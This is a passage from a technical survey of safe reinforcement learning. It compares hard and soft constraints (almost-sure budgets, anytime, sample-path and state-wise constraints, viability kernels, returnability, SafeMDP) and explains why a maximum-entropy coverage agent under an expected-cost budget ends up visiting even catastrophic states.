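On a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, they applied the method to three standard algorithms. They trained each version five times and ran 100 episodes per training run. No episode exceeded the budget with the new method, but some did with the multiplier-based versions of the same algorithms. The paper describes the new policies as safe with probability one, but an agent that fails in 0.5 percent of episodes could also complete 500 without a failure. On robot navigation tasks, a few episodes did exceed the budget.

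The method doesn't prevent overspending during training either. In the later paper, Sootla and colleagues address this with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the intended one. If recent costs are too high, the algorithm lowers the budget again. The experiments suggest that this improves safety during training, but the researchers consider it nearly impossible to avoid all violations when an agent learns without a model of its environment.

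### When noise makes the budget impossible

Suppose a robot has a 0.1 percent chance of slipping at each step, whatever it does, and each slip costs 1. Over 1,000 steps it slips once on average. The probability of more than 25 slips is less than one in a billion billion billion, but it isn't zero, so no policy can meet an almost-sure budget of 25. The smallest almost-sure budget that any policy can meet is 1,000.

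Castellano and colleagues' formula would reveal the problem, because every action at the start would have a minimal budget of 1,000. Sauté RL with an infinite penalty would give every policy an infinite expected cost, so it couldn't distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one. A finite penalty makes them distinguishable again but removes the almost-sure guarantee.

The same difficulty arises in models with Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. A robot whose next position has Gaussian noise can land in any hazard from anywhere, with some tiny probability. Sootla and colleagues say that Gaussian transitions satisfy one of their technical assumptions, but their equivalence result still requires some policy to have a finite cost under the infinite penalty.

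A designer can respond by bounding the noise in the model, which means ignoring outcomes below some probability. This is effectively a chance constraint. Alternatively, the designer can exclude from the budget any costs that no action could have prevented. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, offer a maxim that supports this exclusion, which is that constraints should apply only to things the decision maker controls.

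### Anytime constraints

A budget on the total cost can miss a failure along the way if some costs are negative. For example, a car with a 50-liter tank needs 60 liters to reach the first filling station, where it would take on 40. Its net consumption would be 20 liters, which is within a 50-liter budget, but it runs out of fuel before the station.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment of every possible run:

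P(c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1.

With nonnegative costs, this is the same as an almost-sure budget for the episode.

Finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. An algorithm that could always find the best policy quickly could also solve every knapsack problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

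With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. This result concerns only whether a policy meets the budgets, so it also applies to coverage-seeking agents.

These are worst-case results, and many practical cases are manageable. McMahan and Zhu's exact method starts with a total of zero and lists every combination of state and running total that the agent can reach without an action that might immediately break the budget. It then plans over this list with ordinary algorithms, and backward planning eliminates the dead ends. The amount of computation depends on how many different totals can occur. If each step at the one-way door costs 0 or 1, only 26 totals fit within the budget, but if costs have many decimal places, the number can double with every step. In one test with 15 steps and randomly chosen costs, the method took about a minute.

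The approximate method shortens the list by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit. If an episode has H steps and the unit is ε × B/H, rounding understates the episode's cost by at most ε × B. The resulting policy performs at least as well as the best policy that meets the budget B, but its cost may reach B × (1 + ε). With B = 25 and ε = 0.1, an episode can cost up to 27.5. The method took about two seconds for 100 steps.

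Rounding strictly limits the size of an overspend but not its frequency, so every episode might reach 27.5. A finite penalty discourages frequent overspending, but any single overspend can still be arbitrarily large. Rounding is clearly preferable if 25 is a rough estimate of what a machine can tolerate, but it doesn't help if the machine breaks at 25.1.

McMahan and Zhu can restore the strict limit by running the same method with a smaller budget, about 22.7 in this example. The true cost then stays within 25, but the agent may lose a lot of performance. If the only route to half the environment costs exactly 25, a budget of 22.7 makes that half unreachable. In their tests on random knapsack-like problems with up to 50 steps, the strict and approximate versions achieved similar rewards even in the least favorable trials. Those problems offer many small choices, so a smaller budget does less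 harm there than in an environment with a single high-cost crossing.

### Long-run averages and separate regions

An agent that never resets has no episode total to limit, so the usual constraint limits its long-run average cost per step. Here too, some runs can exceed the limit even when the expected average meets it.

Suppose a robot must settle in one of two valleys and can't leave afterwards. The north valley is free of hazards. Half of the south valley is hazardous, and each step there costs 1. The limit on the average cost per step is 0.1. Four policies compare as follows:

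| Policy | Expected average cost | Average cost in the worst runs | Meets limit in expectation | Meets limit in every run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always north | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| South in 20% of runs, covering it evenly | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| South in 50% of runs, in hazards 10% of the time | 0.05 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Always south, in hazards 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

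Under the second policy, one robot in five spends half its time in hazards forever. Robots in the other valley offset this in the average.

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, study a constraint that excludes this policy by requiring the long-run average cost of each run to stay within the limit with probability one. They show that this sample-path constraint is equivalent to the expected-cost constraint in certain classes of environment but allows different policies in many others.

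If some policy meets the constraint and the agent can travel between all states, a policy that depends only on the current state can come as close to the optimum as desired. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extended this result to environments with separate regions. The agent doesn't need to track its past costs here because any finite amount has no effect on an average over infinite time.

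If the agent never resets, it can't limit the cost of going through the one-way door by waiting until the last 25 steps. Every step beyond the door costs 1, so a sample-path limit of 0.025 forbids going through, while an expected limit of 0.025 permits it in one run out of 40. But if going through incurs only a one-time cost, the long-run average stays the same, however large that cost is. A sample-path constraint therefore protects against permanent exposure to a hazard, but not against a single irreversible accident.

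Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, raised a different objection to constraining expected averages. The best policy under such a constraint may violate Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

Chong and colleagues work through his example. With probability one half, the agent lands in a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it can choose between a region that earns $10 per step and one that earns $20 but puts it in bad states 10 percent of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 percent. An agent facing only that choice should take the $20 region, since 10 percent is within the limit. But measured from the start, taking it would bring the expected share to 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 percent, so the agent must accept $10 because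 of a bad region it has already avoided.

They calculate that the unlucky half of the runs leaves an effective limit of only 5 percent for the lucky half. Averaging over runs can also loosen the limit. If an agent reaches a dangerous region in 5 percent of runs and avoids bad states in the others, it can spend all its time in that region in bad states, and its expected share of time in bad states will still be only 5 percent. A limit on the expected average therefore does not effectively constrain what the agent does in regions it rarely enters.

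A sample-path constraint removes this dependence on runs that didn't happen, but it has no solution in Haviv's example because half of the runs end in the 20 percent region whatever the agent does. A designer could follow Chong and colleagues' maxim by setting a separate limit for each region and applying each limit only where the agent has a choice.

### Extending the running total to endless tasks

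*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adapts the running-budget idea to agents that never reset. It adds a state variable that tracks how far the agent's total cost has exceeded its budget, and low-cost steps can reduce this excess.

The method replaces the infinite penalty with a function of this running total that is zero while the agent is within its limit, then rises gently at first and linearly after that. At each step, the agent's reward falls by any increase in this function and rises by any decrease. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on where the running total ends. The proof works because the function's slope is bounded, which keeps the penalty at any single step from becoming very large.

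With high probability, the total budget overrun and the reward lost during learning both grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps, each is on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per step, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Unlike the guarantee for Sauté RL, this one covers the learning period. But it holds only with high probability, allows some overrun, and lets periods under budget offset periods over budget within the same run.

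The theorem doesn't apply to the one-way door. It requires that the agent be able to travel between all states, except those it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The near side of the door fits neither description, because the agent can stay there forever but can't return after leaving.

### Unpredictable behavior with a guaranteed task

Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, combine a probability-one requirement with an entropy objective. As in the work of Savas and colleagues, a formula in temporal logic defines the task, and the aim is to make the agent's path hard to predict. Here, however, the agent must complete the task with probability one, and it maximizes entropy per step over the long run. This entropy rate stays finite when the total entropy of an endless path would not:

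entropy rate = Σ p(s) × L(s), summed over all states,

where p(s) is the long-run share of time in state s and L(s) is the entropy of the agent's next move from there.

The method first finds every region where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the task, and calculates the highest entropy rate in each. It then works backward from the regions that have no exit. In each earlier region, it compares the entropy rate from staying with the best rate the agent can expect from moving on. It runs in polynomial time in the size of the environment combined with the automaton that tracks the task. Unlike an anytime budget, the task doesn't require tracking a running total of costs, which could take a huge number of values.

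In one case study, a simulated robot moves through five regions connected by one-way passages and must keep returning to certain marked cells forever. It can travel back and forth between two of the regions, which together form the largest area where it can complete the task. The optimal policy takes the robot there permanently, because a larger area allows less predictable paths. An observer then needs an average of 2.56 yes-or-no questions per step to follow the robot, compared with zero under a policy that maximizes total entropy, because that policy eventually becomes deterministic.

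This policy completes its task with certainty but is poor at coverage. In the long run, the robot visits only about 130 of the 310 states. It also goes through one-way passages that it can never use again, and nothing in the task discourages this. The designer could require the robot to keep returning to its starting region, but that region contains no marked cells, so no policy could then satisfy the whole task.

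## State-wise hard constraints and irreversible states

An almost-sure budget caps the total cost of an episode but leaves the agent to decide when to incur it. For some dangers a total makes little sense. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One bad release breaks the glass, however careful the robot is for the rest of the episode. A state-wise constraint therefore applies to each step separately:

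c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w for every step t, with probability one,

where w is the limit. If an unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs nothing, any w below 1 bans unsafe steps.

A similar-looking condition limits only the expected cost at each step:

E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ x for every step t.

Wachi and colleagues call both conditions instantaneous, but this one still averages over episodes. With x at 0.025, an agent can go through the one-way door at the first step in 2.5 percent of episodes. Those episodes cost 1,000 each, but the expected cost at every step is only 0.025. The condition is stricter than a total budget of 25 in that the agent can no longer enter with 25 steps left in every episode, because each of those steps would have an expected cost of 1. But Wachi and colleagues show that an ordinary expected-cost budget can also be written this way if the limit may change from step to step,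 so checking the cost at every step doesn't by itself make a constraint hard.

### A mean of exactly zero

An expected-cost budget is a hard constraint only when it is zero, because nonnegative costs can't average zero if any possible episode has a cost. An expected-cost budget of zero allows the same policies as a 0 percent limit on the probability of entry, a CVaR limit of zero, an almost-sure budget of zero or a state-wise limit of zero.

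Discounting doesn't change this, because it gives every step some positive weight. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) uses costs whose expected discounted total is positive exactly when a policy is unsafe, and notes that the choice of discount factor doesn't matter.

The equivalence fails for any positive budget. With a budget of 0.001, the agent can go through the one-way door at the first step in one episode out of a million, or at the last step in one out of 1,000. In general, if the smallest nonzero cost is m, a budget of d allows some cost in up to a fraction d/m of episodes.

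Two conditions are easy to overlook. The costs must not be negative, because negative costs on safe steps could offset positive ones, as in the grid experiment of Wolf and colleagues. The true mean cost must also be zero, not just the measured mean. After a thousand episodes without any cost, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### States that are already lost

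An agent that must never enter an unsafe state also has to avoid the states from which it can't help reaching one. Massiani and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pendulum that counts as failed once it leans more than 90 degrees, and rewarded the agent for leaning it toward 40 degrees. At 40 degrees the pendulum hasn't failed, but the motor is too weak to stop it from falling further, so it will eventually fail. Control theorists call the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel, and a hard constraint has to keep the agent inside it.

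This larger ban is needed only if an experimenter can't halt every run just before a failure. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) assumes in its problem formulation that once a run has started, nobody can stop it until the task is finished.

For a small environment with known transitions, a simple procedure finds the kernel:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
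2. In every unmarked state, cross out each action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Take a boat on a river with two lanes of six cells each, where the sixth cell of each lane is a waterfall. In the calm lane, the boat can stay where it is, move one cell up or down the river, or cross to the fast lane. In the fast lane, it can row against the current, which still carries it one cell downstream, or steer back to the calm lane while drifting two cells. The procedure gives:

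| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm lane | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Waterfall |
| Fast lane | Safe | Safe | Safe | Lost (second pass) | Lost (first pass) | Waterfall |

Both actions from cell 5 of the fast lane take the boat over the edge, so the first pass marks that cell. From cell 4, steering also takes the boat over the edge and rowing leads to cell 5, so the second pass marks cell 4. From cell 3, rowing leads to a marked cell, but steering brings the boat to cell 5 of the calm lane, where it can stay. The third pass therefore marks nothing, and eight of the twelve cells are safe.

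The safe actions don't always look cautious. From cell 3, rowing leaves the boat two cells from the edge and steering leaves it one cell away, but only steering saves it. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow rowing, and would also allow the boat to cross into the fast lane at cell 5.

If transitions are random, the procedure crosses out any action that could lead to a marked state, however unlikely that outcome is. This procedure is the zero-budget case of the minimal-budget calculation by Castellano and colleagues. If episodes have a fixed length, the planner works backward from the last step and finds a separate safe set for each step. For instance, cell 4 of the fast lane is safe with one step left, because the boat can row to cell 5 before the episode ends.

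A designer who uses penalties instead of a ban can still use the list of lost states. If the penalty applies only at failure, discounting shrinks it at every step between the fatal decision and the failure. Massiani and colleagues note that the penalty needed can grow exponentially with the longest such delay. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a delay of 20 steps, it has to be about eight times as large as with no delay. Applying the penalty when the agent enters a lost state removes this delay.

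### Restricting the agent's actions

Given the safe actions in each state, the planner can withhold the others. A mask hides unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent then maximizes state entropy using only the safe actions. The achievable occupancies form a convex set, as they do under an almost-sure budget.

When the allowed probability of reaching a bad state is zero, one list of permitted actions covers every safe policy, because each permitted action keeps the agent in the safe set and so does any combination of them. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) restricts an agent's actions before it starts exploring, but allows a small probability of reaching a bad state. In one of its examples, the limit is 30 percent and the agent makes two choices, each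 with a risky option. Either risky option is acceptable alone, but taking both raises the probability to 36 percent. A list of permitted actions can't forbid only the combination, and the number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The list also doesn't depend on the reward, which is convenient for coverage because the reward −log p(s) changes throughout training. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that learns which actions carry no risk of damage, independently of the reward and in finite expected time. But the algorithm learns from observed damage, so it protects the agent only after the agent has found the dangers.

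In large environments, designers often replace the exact list with a neural network that predicts whether an action will lead to an unsafe state. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that draw new actions until one is predicted to be safe, and others that shift the proposed action to the nearest one predicted to be safe. If the network's predictions are wrong, the formal guarantee no longer holds.

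In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use an externally supplied safety rule instead of learned predictions. The rule determines which actions are permitted in each state. The learner can propose any action, and a guard executes the nearest permitted one. When estimating the value of future states, the learner considers only permitted actions. They tested the method on Atari games and measured exploration directly. Their agent covered more states, and did so more evenly, than agents with three other safety mechanisms. Its coverage was close to that of an agent without a guard.

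That result is encouraging for coverage, but the agent was pursuing game rewards, with a bonus for random actions rather than for state entropy. The guard also did not prevent every violation. In the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the guard, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. The guard's rule presumably missed some of the dangers that the test counted, since a rule that covered them all would have prevented every violation.

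Even a correct list can fail if the agent's movements are less exact than the planner assumed. Massiani and colleagues found that rewarding random actions gives some protection. An agent beside a cliff has fewer permitted actions, so it can't act as randomly there, and it learns to keep its distance. They trained agents on a pendulum and a hopping robot without noise, then added noise to the actions and ran 100 episodes at each setting. Agents trained with a larger randomness bonus withstood stronger noise, though some hopping robots learned to stand still.

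State entropy provides no such buffer. It counts the cell beside the cliff as much as any other, so a coverage-seeking agent will visit that cell about as often as the rest. A designer who expects noise has to include that noise when computing the safe set.

### Being able to get back

An agent can avoid every unsafe state and still end up somewhere it can't leave. For example, a harmless valley with steep sides would pass the elimination procedure, since the agent can stay there forever without failing. Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition of safety on a separate requirement, returnability.

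They imagine that the experimenter recalls the agent at a random time T. The agent's exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

E[Pr(the agent gets from s_T back to s_0)] ≥ δ,

where s_0 is the home state and the average covers the agent's path, the recall time and the environments that the agent considers possible. Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher value is safer. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require certainty because most real systems always have some tiny chance of breaking.

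The same return policy has to work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back from a room is through either the upper door or the lower one, and a wrong guess is fatal. A way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which door to take, so entering the room isn't safe.

They also show that a list of safe states can't express the requirement when δ is below 1. In their example, a policy that occasionally passes through a risky state is safe at a level of 0.8, while another policy that uses the same state is certain to end in a trap. Safety therefore depends on how often the agent takes the risk and what it does next. Junges and colleagues met the same difficulty, and in both cases it disappears when the agent must be certain of returning in a known environment.

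Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard when the environment is uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve a stricter problem in two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home, and record a lower bound v(s) on that chance for every state s.
2. Find the policy that explores most while keeping the average of v(s) at the time of recall at or above δ.

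The lower bound comes from subtracting a penalty for every transition whose probability is uncertain. The second step is an ordinary CMDP in which a state's cost is 1 − v(s). The constraint therefore has the usual weakness of limiting only an average. With recall times averaging 1,000 steps and δ at 0.98, a plan to go through a one-way door for good at step 3,910 would satisfy it, because only 2 percent of recalls come later than that. The algorithm replans after every step, which would keep postponing the move through the door. But each new plan gets the full risk allowance again, so δ doesn't limit the risk over a whole run.

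### Exploring more by staying free to leave

The first experiments used grids in which every square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of adjacent squares when it reaches a square. In one grid, moving east would be irreversible if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five possible, so the move was 80 percent safe. The agent avoided the move at δ = 1 but made it at a lower δ, even though the method overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

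In randomly generated grids, the constrained agents uncovered more of the map than the unconstrained ones. The unconstrained agents kept entering places they couldn't leave, and then couldn't explore any further.

A second experiment simulated a rover on a two-square-kilometer area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The score is the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, so higher is better:

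| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. At δ = 1, it couldn't explore safely at all. Even with δ at 0.98, a rover that treated its average forecast of the terrain as fact did as badly as the unconstrained one.

These scores measure what the rover learned about the map, not the entropy of the states it visited. The rover never resets, so a trap ends its exploration and caution helps it explore more. An agent that maximizes state entropy over resettable episodes loses much less in a trap, because it starts again in the next episode and the time in the trap may even count as coverage. Such an agent needs an explicit constraint to keep it out of traps.

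### The one-way door: a ban or a limit on each step

Every step beyond the one-way door costs 1. A per-step cost limit of 1 or more therefore lets the agent enter at the first step of every episode and accumulate a cost of 1,000, while any lower limit prevents it from ever entering. The table also includes a returnability requirement in which the recall always comes at the end of the episode.

| Rule | Episodes that can end on the far side | Highest cost |
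| --- | --- | --- |
| No step may cost more than 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of at most 0.025 at every step | 2.5% | 1,000 |
| 98% chance of being able to return at the end | 2% | 1,000 |
| No step may cost more than 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| The agent may never enter the far side | 0% | 0 |

A limit that shrinks with the remaining budget would reproduce the almost-sure budget.

The last two rules in the table agree only because every step beyond the door has a cost. If the designer had labeled just one far room as unsafe, a limit of 0.5 per step would let the agent through the door in every episode, as long as it could stay out of that room. The agent would then be stuck in the harmless rooms. Banning the whole far side prevents this, and so does requiring that the agent be certain to be able to return. The returnability requirement also works without anyone labeling the far side in advance,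 though someone or something has to know that the door opens only one way.

The ban leaves every near-side state available. The agent can always decline to go through, so the elimination procedure removes only the action of entering.

### Learning which states are safe

So far the planner has known where the dangers are. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider an agent that has to find out without making a single mistake. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, relies on four assumptions:

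- There are finitely many states, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads.
- Each state has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a known threshold. The agent can measure it only with noise.
- The safety value changes smoothly, so nearby states have similar values.
- The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move around in freely.

Smoothness lets the agent judge whether a state is safe before visiting it. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the safety value changes by at most 1 per meter. If the agent is confident that the value at its position is at least 5, every state within two meters must be safe. SafeMDP adds such a state to its explorable set only if the agent can also reach it from that set and return through states already classified as safe. The agent then travels to the most uncertain state whose measurement might enlarge the set,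 measures its safety value, and repeats the process.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores the whole safely reachable region to a chosen accuracy. This probability applies to the entire run. The exploration takes a finite number of measurements, which depends mainly on the size of the region and the smoothness of the safety value.

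The test map for SafeMDP covered 120 by 70 meters of Mars and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. An agent that checked slopes but not whether it could return soon got stuck. Another checked return routes but ignored slopes, and it entered the crater because its model treated the terrain as flat.

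For the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the proof's settings, which would have made the rover very cautious, with narrower confidence intervals that aim at safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also tuned the model to the terrain. The rover's clean record shows that the method can work well, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment.

SafeMDP is designed to classify every reachable state once, while a coverage-seeking agent is designed to keep visiting them evenly. A designer could combine the two by running SafeMDP first and then maximizing state entropy inside the region it has certified.

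*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) drops the assumption that each action has only one possible outcome. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the safety values, but it knows which next states are possible after each action, and it starts with one safe policy. In each episode, the algorithm estimates the safety values pessimistically and computes a safe set for every step, working backward from the last. With high probability, every step of every episode stays within the limit.

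They also bound the reward lost during learning. Over K episodes, the bound grows roughly as √K/Δ, where Δ measures how far the initial safe policy stays below the limit, so halving Δ doubles the bound. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since Shi and colleagues prove that every safe algorithm loses an amount that grows as Δ shrinks. These bounds assume a fixed reward, so they don't apply directly to state entropy. The safety guarantee should carry over because it doesn't involve the reward.

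*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also requires hard limits to hold throughout training, for applications in planetary exploration and healthcare. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that meet this requirement from those that produce a safe final policy but may use unsafe ones during training. The second kind is often good enough in a simulator, but not for an agent that explores with real equipment.

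### Objections to hard limits

A fair criticism of hard limits is that they require knowledge an exploring agent doesn't have. Without a safe starting set, nothing protects the agent in its first episode. Shi and colleagues add that the agent must know the possible outcomes of each action. An agent that expects a nonexistent danger may never try a good action, and one that overlooks a real danger may run into it. Softer constraints don't supply this knowledge either, but they let the agent acquire it through accidents. Engineers can often provide a modest starting set, such as a patch of flat ground or an existing controller that performs poorly but safely.

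A second complaint, that a limit isn't really hard if it holds only with high probability, is true, but this probability means something different from the one in a chance constraint. If an agent may fail in 5 percent of episodes, a designer should expect up to 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. If a learning guarantee holds with 95 percent probability, there is a 95 percent chance of no failures at all. In the other 5 percent of cases, the guarantee doesn't limit failures, and the agent may fail repeatedly because its confidence intervals are wrong. The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. SafeMDP can fail at an abrupt cliff in terrain that the designer assumed to be smooth, however small the stated error probability is.

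Noise can make a ban impossible to satisfy, just as it can an almost-sure budget. Suppose that, whatever the boat does, a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying it one cell downstream from any position. The elimination procedure marks cell 5 of the calm lane first, then cell 4, and continues until no safe cell is left. The framework offers no good solution, so the designer has to accept some risk, for example by ignoring sufficiently rare gusts.

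For coverage, the main objection to hard limits is that they can exclude large safe areas. SafeMDP left some safe ground near the crater unexplored because it needed more data to be confident. More measurements can recover that ground, but SafeMDP will never reach a safe plateau beyond an unsafe slope without a different safe route or a second safe starting point. An agent that must return home also can't enter a harmless valley if its sides are too steep to climb back out. Zhao and colleagues observe that methods with guarantees during training generally explore less than those that only aim for a safe final policy. This caution benefited the Mars rover because it could not be reset after a fatal mistake, but for an agent that resets after every episode, it only reduces coverage.

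## What a maximum-entropy agent does with each allowance

A constraint determines which policies are acceptable, and the objective determines which of them the agent adopts. A budget that permits one disaster in 40 episodes is harmful only if the agent has a reason to cause one. An agent that maximizes state entropy usually does, because the first visits to a state increase entropy more than later ones.

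### The value of a first visit

A state with occupancy p contributes −p log p to the state entropy. The slope of this function is −log p − 1, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The slope is 3.6 at an occupancy of 1 percent, 8.2 at 0.01 percent and 26.6 at one in a trillion.

Suppose an agent divides its time evenly among 99 places and could also visit a hundredth, where the designer has set a penalty of 20 nats per unit of occupancy. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) If the agent moves a share ε of its time to the new place, its net gain is

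−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε × (log 99 + 20).

The last term shrinks in proportion to ε, while the first shrinks more slowly, so for any finite penalty the gain is positive when ε is small enough. With a penalty of 20, the gain is largest when ε is about 2 in 100 billion.

Li, Yang and Zhang proved the equivalent result for actions in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They considered agents that earn a task reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the slope of the bonus is infinite at zero probability, as it is for Shannon entropy, the best policy gives every action a positive probability in every state. They warn that this includes terrible actions and can make the policy unsafe.

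### From single choices to whole episodes

In most environments, an agent can shift a small share of its time to a new state only by following a policy that gets there, and it may incur costs and waste time on the way. The infinite slope still outweighs these losses under an expected-cost budget.

Suppose the environment has finitely many states, all costs are finite, and at least one policy has a mean cost strictly below the budget d. Suppose also that the best policy within the budget never visits some reachable state x. The agent could then change its behavior as follows:

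1. In a small fraction ε of episodes, it follows a policy that sometimes reaches x. Call this policy's mean cost R.
2. If R is above the budget, it also follows the strictly safe policy, with mean cost S, in a fraction kε of episodes, where k = (R − d)/(d − S). The savings offset the extra cost.
3. In all other episodes, it behaves as before.

At the one-way door, k is 975/25 = 39, so the agent offsets each reckless episode with 39 harmless ones.

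The change takes time away from states the agent already visits, which lowers the entropy by at most some constant times ε. The visits to x raise it by about rε × log(1/(rε)), where r is the share of time the new policy spends in x. The logarithm exceeds any constant for small enough ε, so the total entropy rises. The original policy therefore wasn't optimal, so the exact optimum visits every reachable state, including catastrophic and absorbing ones.

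The tutorial *Information Theory and Statistics* proves the same point for probability distributions in general. In a closed convex set of distributions, the member closest to a fixed reference distribution gives positive probability to every outcome that has positive probability under some member. If the reference is uniform, the closest member is the one with the highest entropy, and the proof again relies on the infinite slope. The theorem covers expected-cost budgets because the occupancies that an agent can achieve within such a budget form a closed convex set. It also covers almost-sure budgets, so under an almost-sure budget of 25, a maximum-entropy agent visits every state it can reach without any risk of exceeding 25, and no others.

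The visits may still be rare. If no offset is needed and H is the current entropy, a simple bound guarantees an improvement once log(1/ε) exceeds 1 + H/r. For a policy that spends 1 percent of its time in x, and an entropy of 4.6, the bound requires ε below about 10^−200. The optimum may visit x far more often than this, but that doesn't follow from this argument alone.

### The shape of each allowance

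To see how often the agent visits each state, assume first that it can divide its time freely. Under an expected-cost budget, an extra moment in any state must then be worth the same, so −log p(s) − λc(s) is equal for all states. Here λ is the price of cost, the value at which the safety weight would settle. Therefore

p(s) = exp(−λc(s))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional unit of cost reduces a state's share by the same factor.

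Tian (2025), in *Stability of Maximum-Entropy Inference in Finite Dimensions*, proves a version of this result for quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions. If the required averages lie strictly inside the achievable range, the highest-entropy distribution has the exponential form and gives every outcome a positive probability. At the edge of the range, it may give some outcomes zero probability, and it is the limit of exponential distributions whose averages lie inside the range. When costs are nonnegative, a budget of zero is at the edge and amounts to a hard ban.

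Transitions distort the exponential shape, because the agent may have to pass through costly states to reach free ones. A lower bound still holds for any state x in which the agent could spend a whole episode:

p(x) ≥ exp(−H − λ(c(x) − b)),

where H is the optimal entropy and b is the budget per step. If the agent visited x any less, switching a few episodes to x would pay for itself. This applies to a room just beyond the one-way door, where an agent that enters at the first step can stay until the end.

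A chance constraint produces a very different distribution. *Information Theory and Statistics* shows that when the total probability of each group of outcomes is fixed, the distribution closest to the reference keeps the reference's proportions within each group. With a uniform reference, an agent that may enter an unsafe set in 5 percent of episodes spreads that 5 percent evenly over the set, so a place where it scratches its paint gets the same share as one where it hits a person. The limit has no effect if spreading visits evenly over all outcomes would already put less than 5 percent in the unsafe set.

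For CVaR, the threshold t splits the costs in two. Below t, cost has no influence on how often the agent visits a state. Above it, the share falls exponentially with the excess:

p(s) ∝ exp(−λ × max(0, c(s) − t)).

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, derived a similar tail for financial portfolios. They fix the probability that a loss passes a threshold, the average loss beyond it and the overall mean return, then find the distribution of returns with the highest entropy. In that distribution, the excess loss over the threshold is exponentially distributed. For example, suppose 5 percent of episodes cost more than 100, and those episodes cost 150 on average. With an exponential tail, about 1.8 percent of all episodes cost more than 150, and 0.034 percent cost more than 350. As the tail average approaches the threshold, the tail shrinks to a single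 spike there.

The entropy that Geman and colleagues use measures uncertainty about the size of a return, whereas state entropy measures the spread of visits. Maximizing either one gives the same tail only if the environment has the same number of states at every cost level. If there are more states at high costs, a coverage-seeking agent has a heavier tail. Geman and colleagues also need a further constraint, such as the one on the mean, because tail limits alone would let the entropy grow without limit as the returns spread over a wider range, which can't happen with a finite set of states.

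Under a hard ban, the agent spreads its visits evenly over the permitted states and never visits the others. Its behavior can still vary inside the permitted region. Savas and colleagues tested this with an agent that maximized the entropy of its paths through a grid, where it had to reach a target and avoid absorbing red cells with probability one. When its expected time was limited to 14 steps, the minimum for the task, the agent followed only the shortest paths. With a limit of 60 steps, it took many routes and visited much more of the grid.

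### One hundred places

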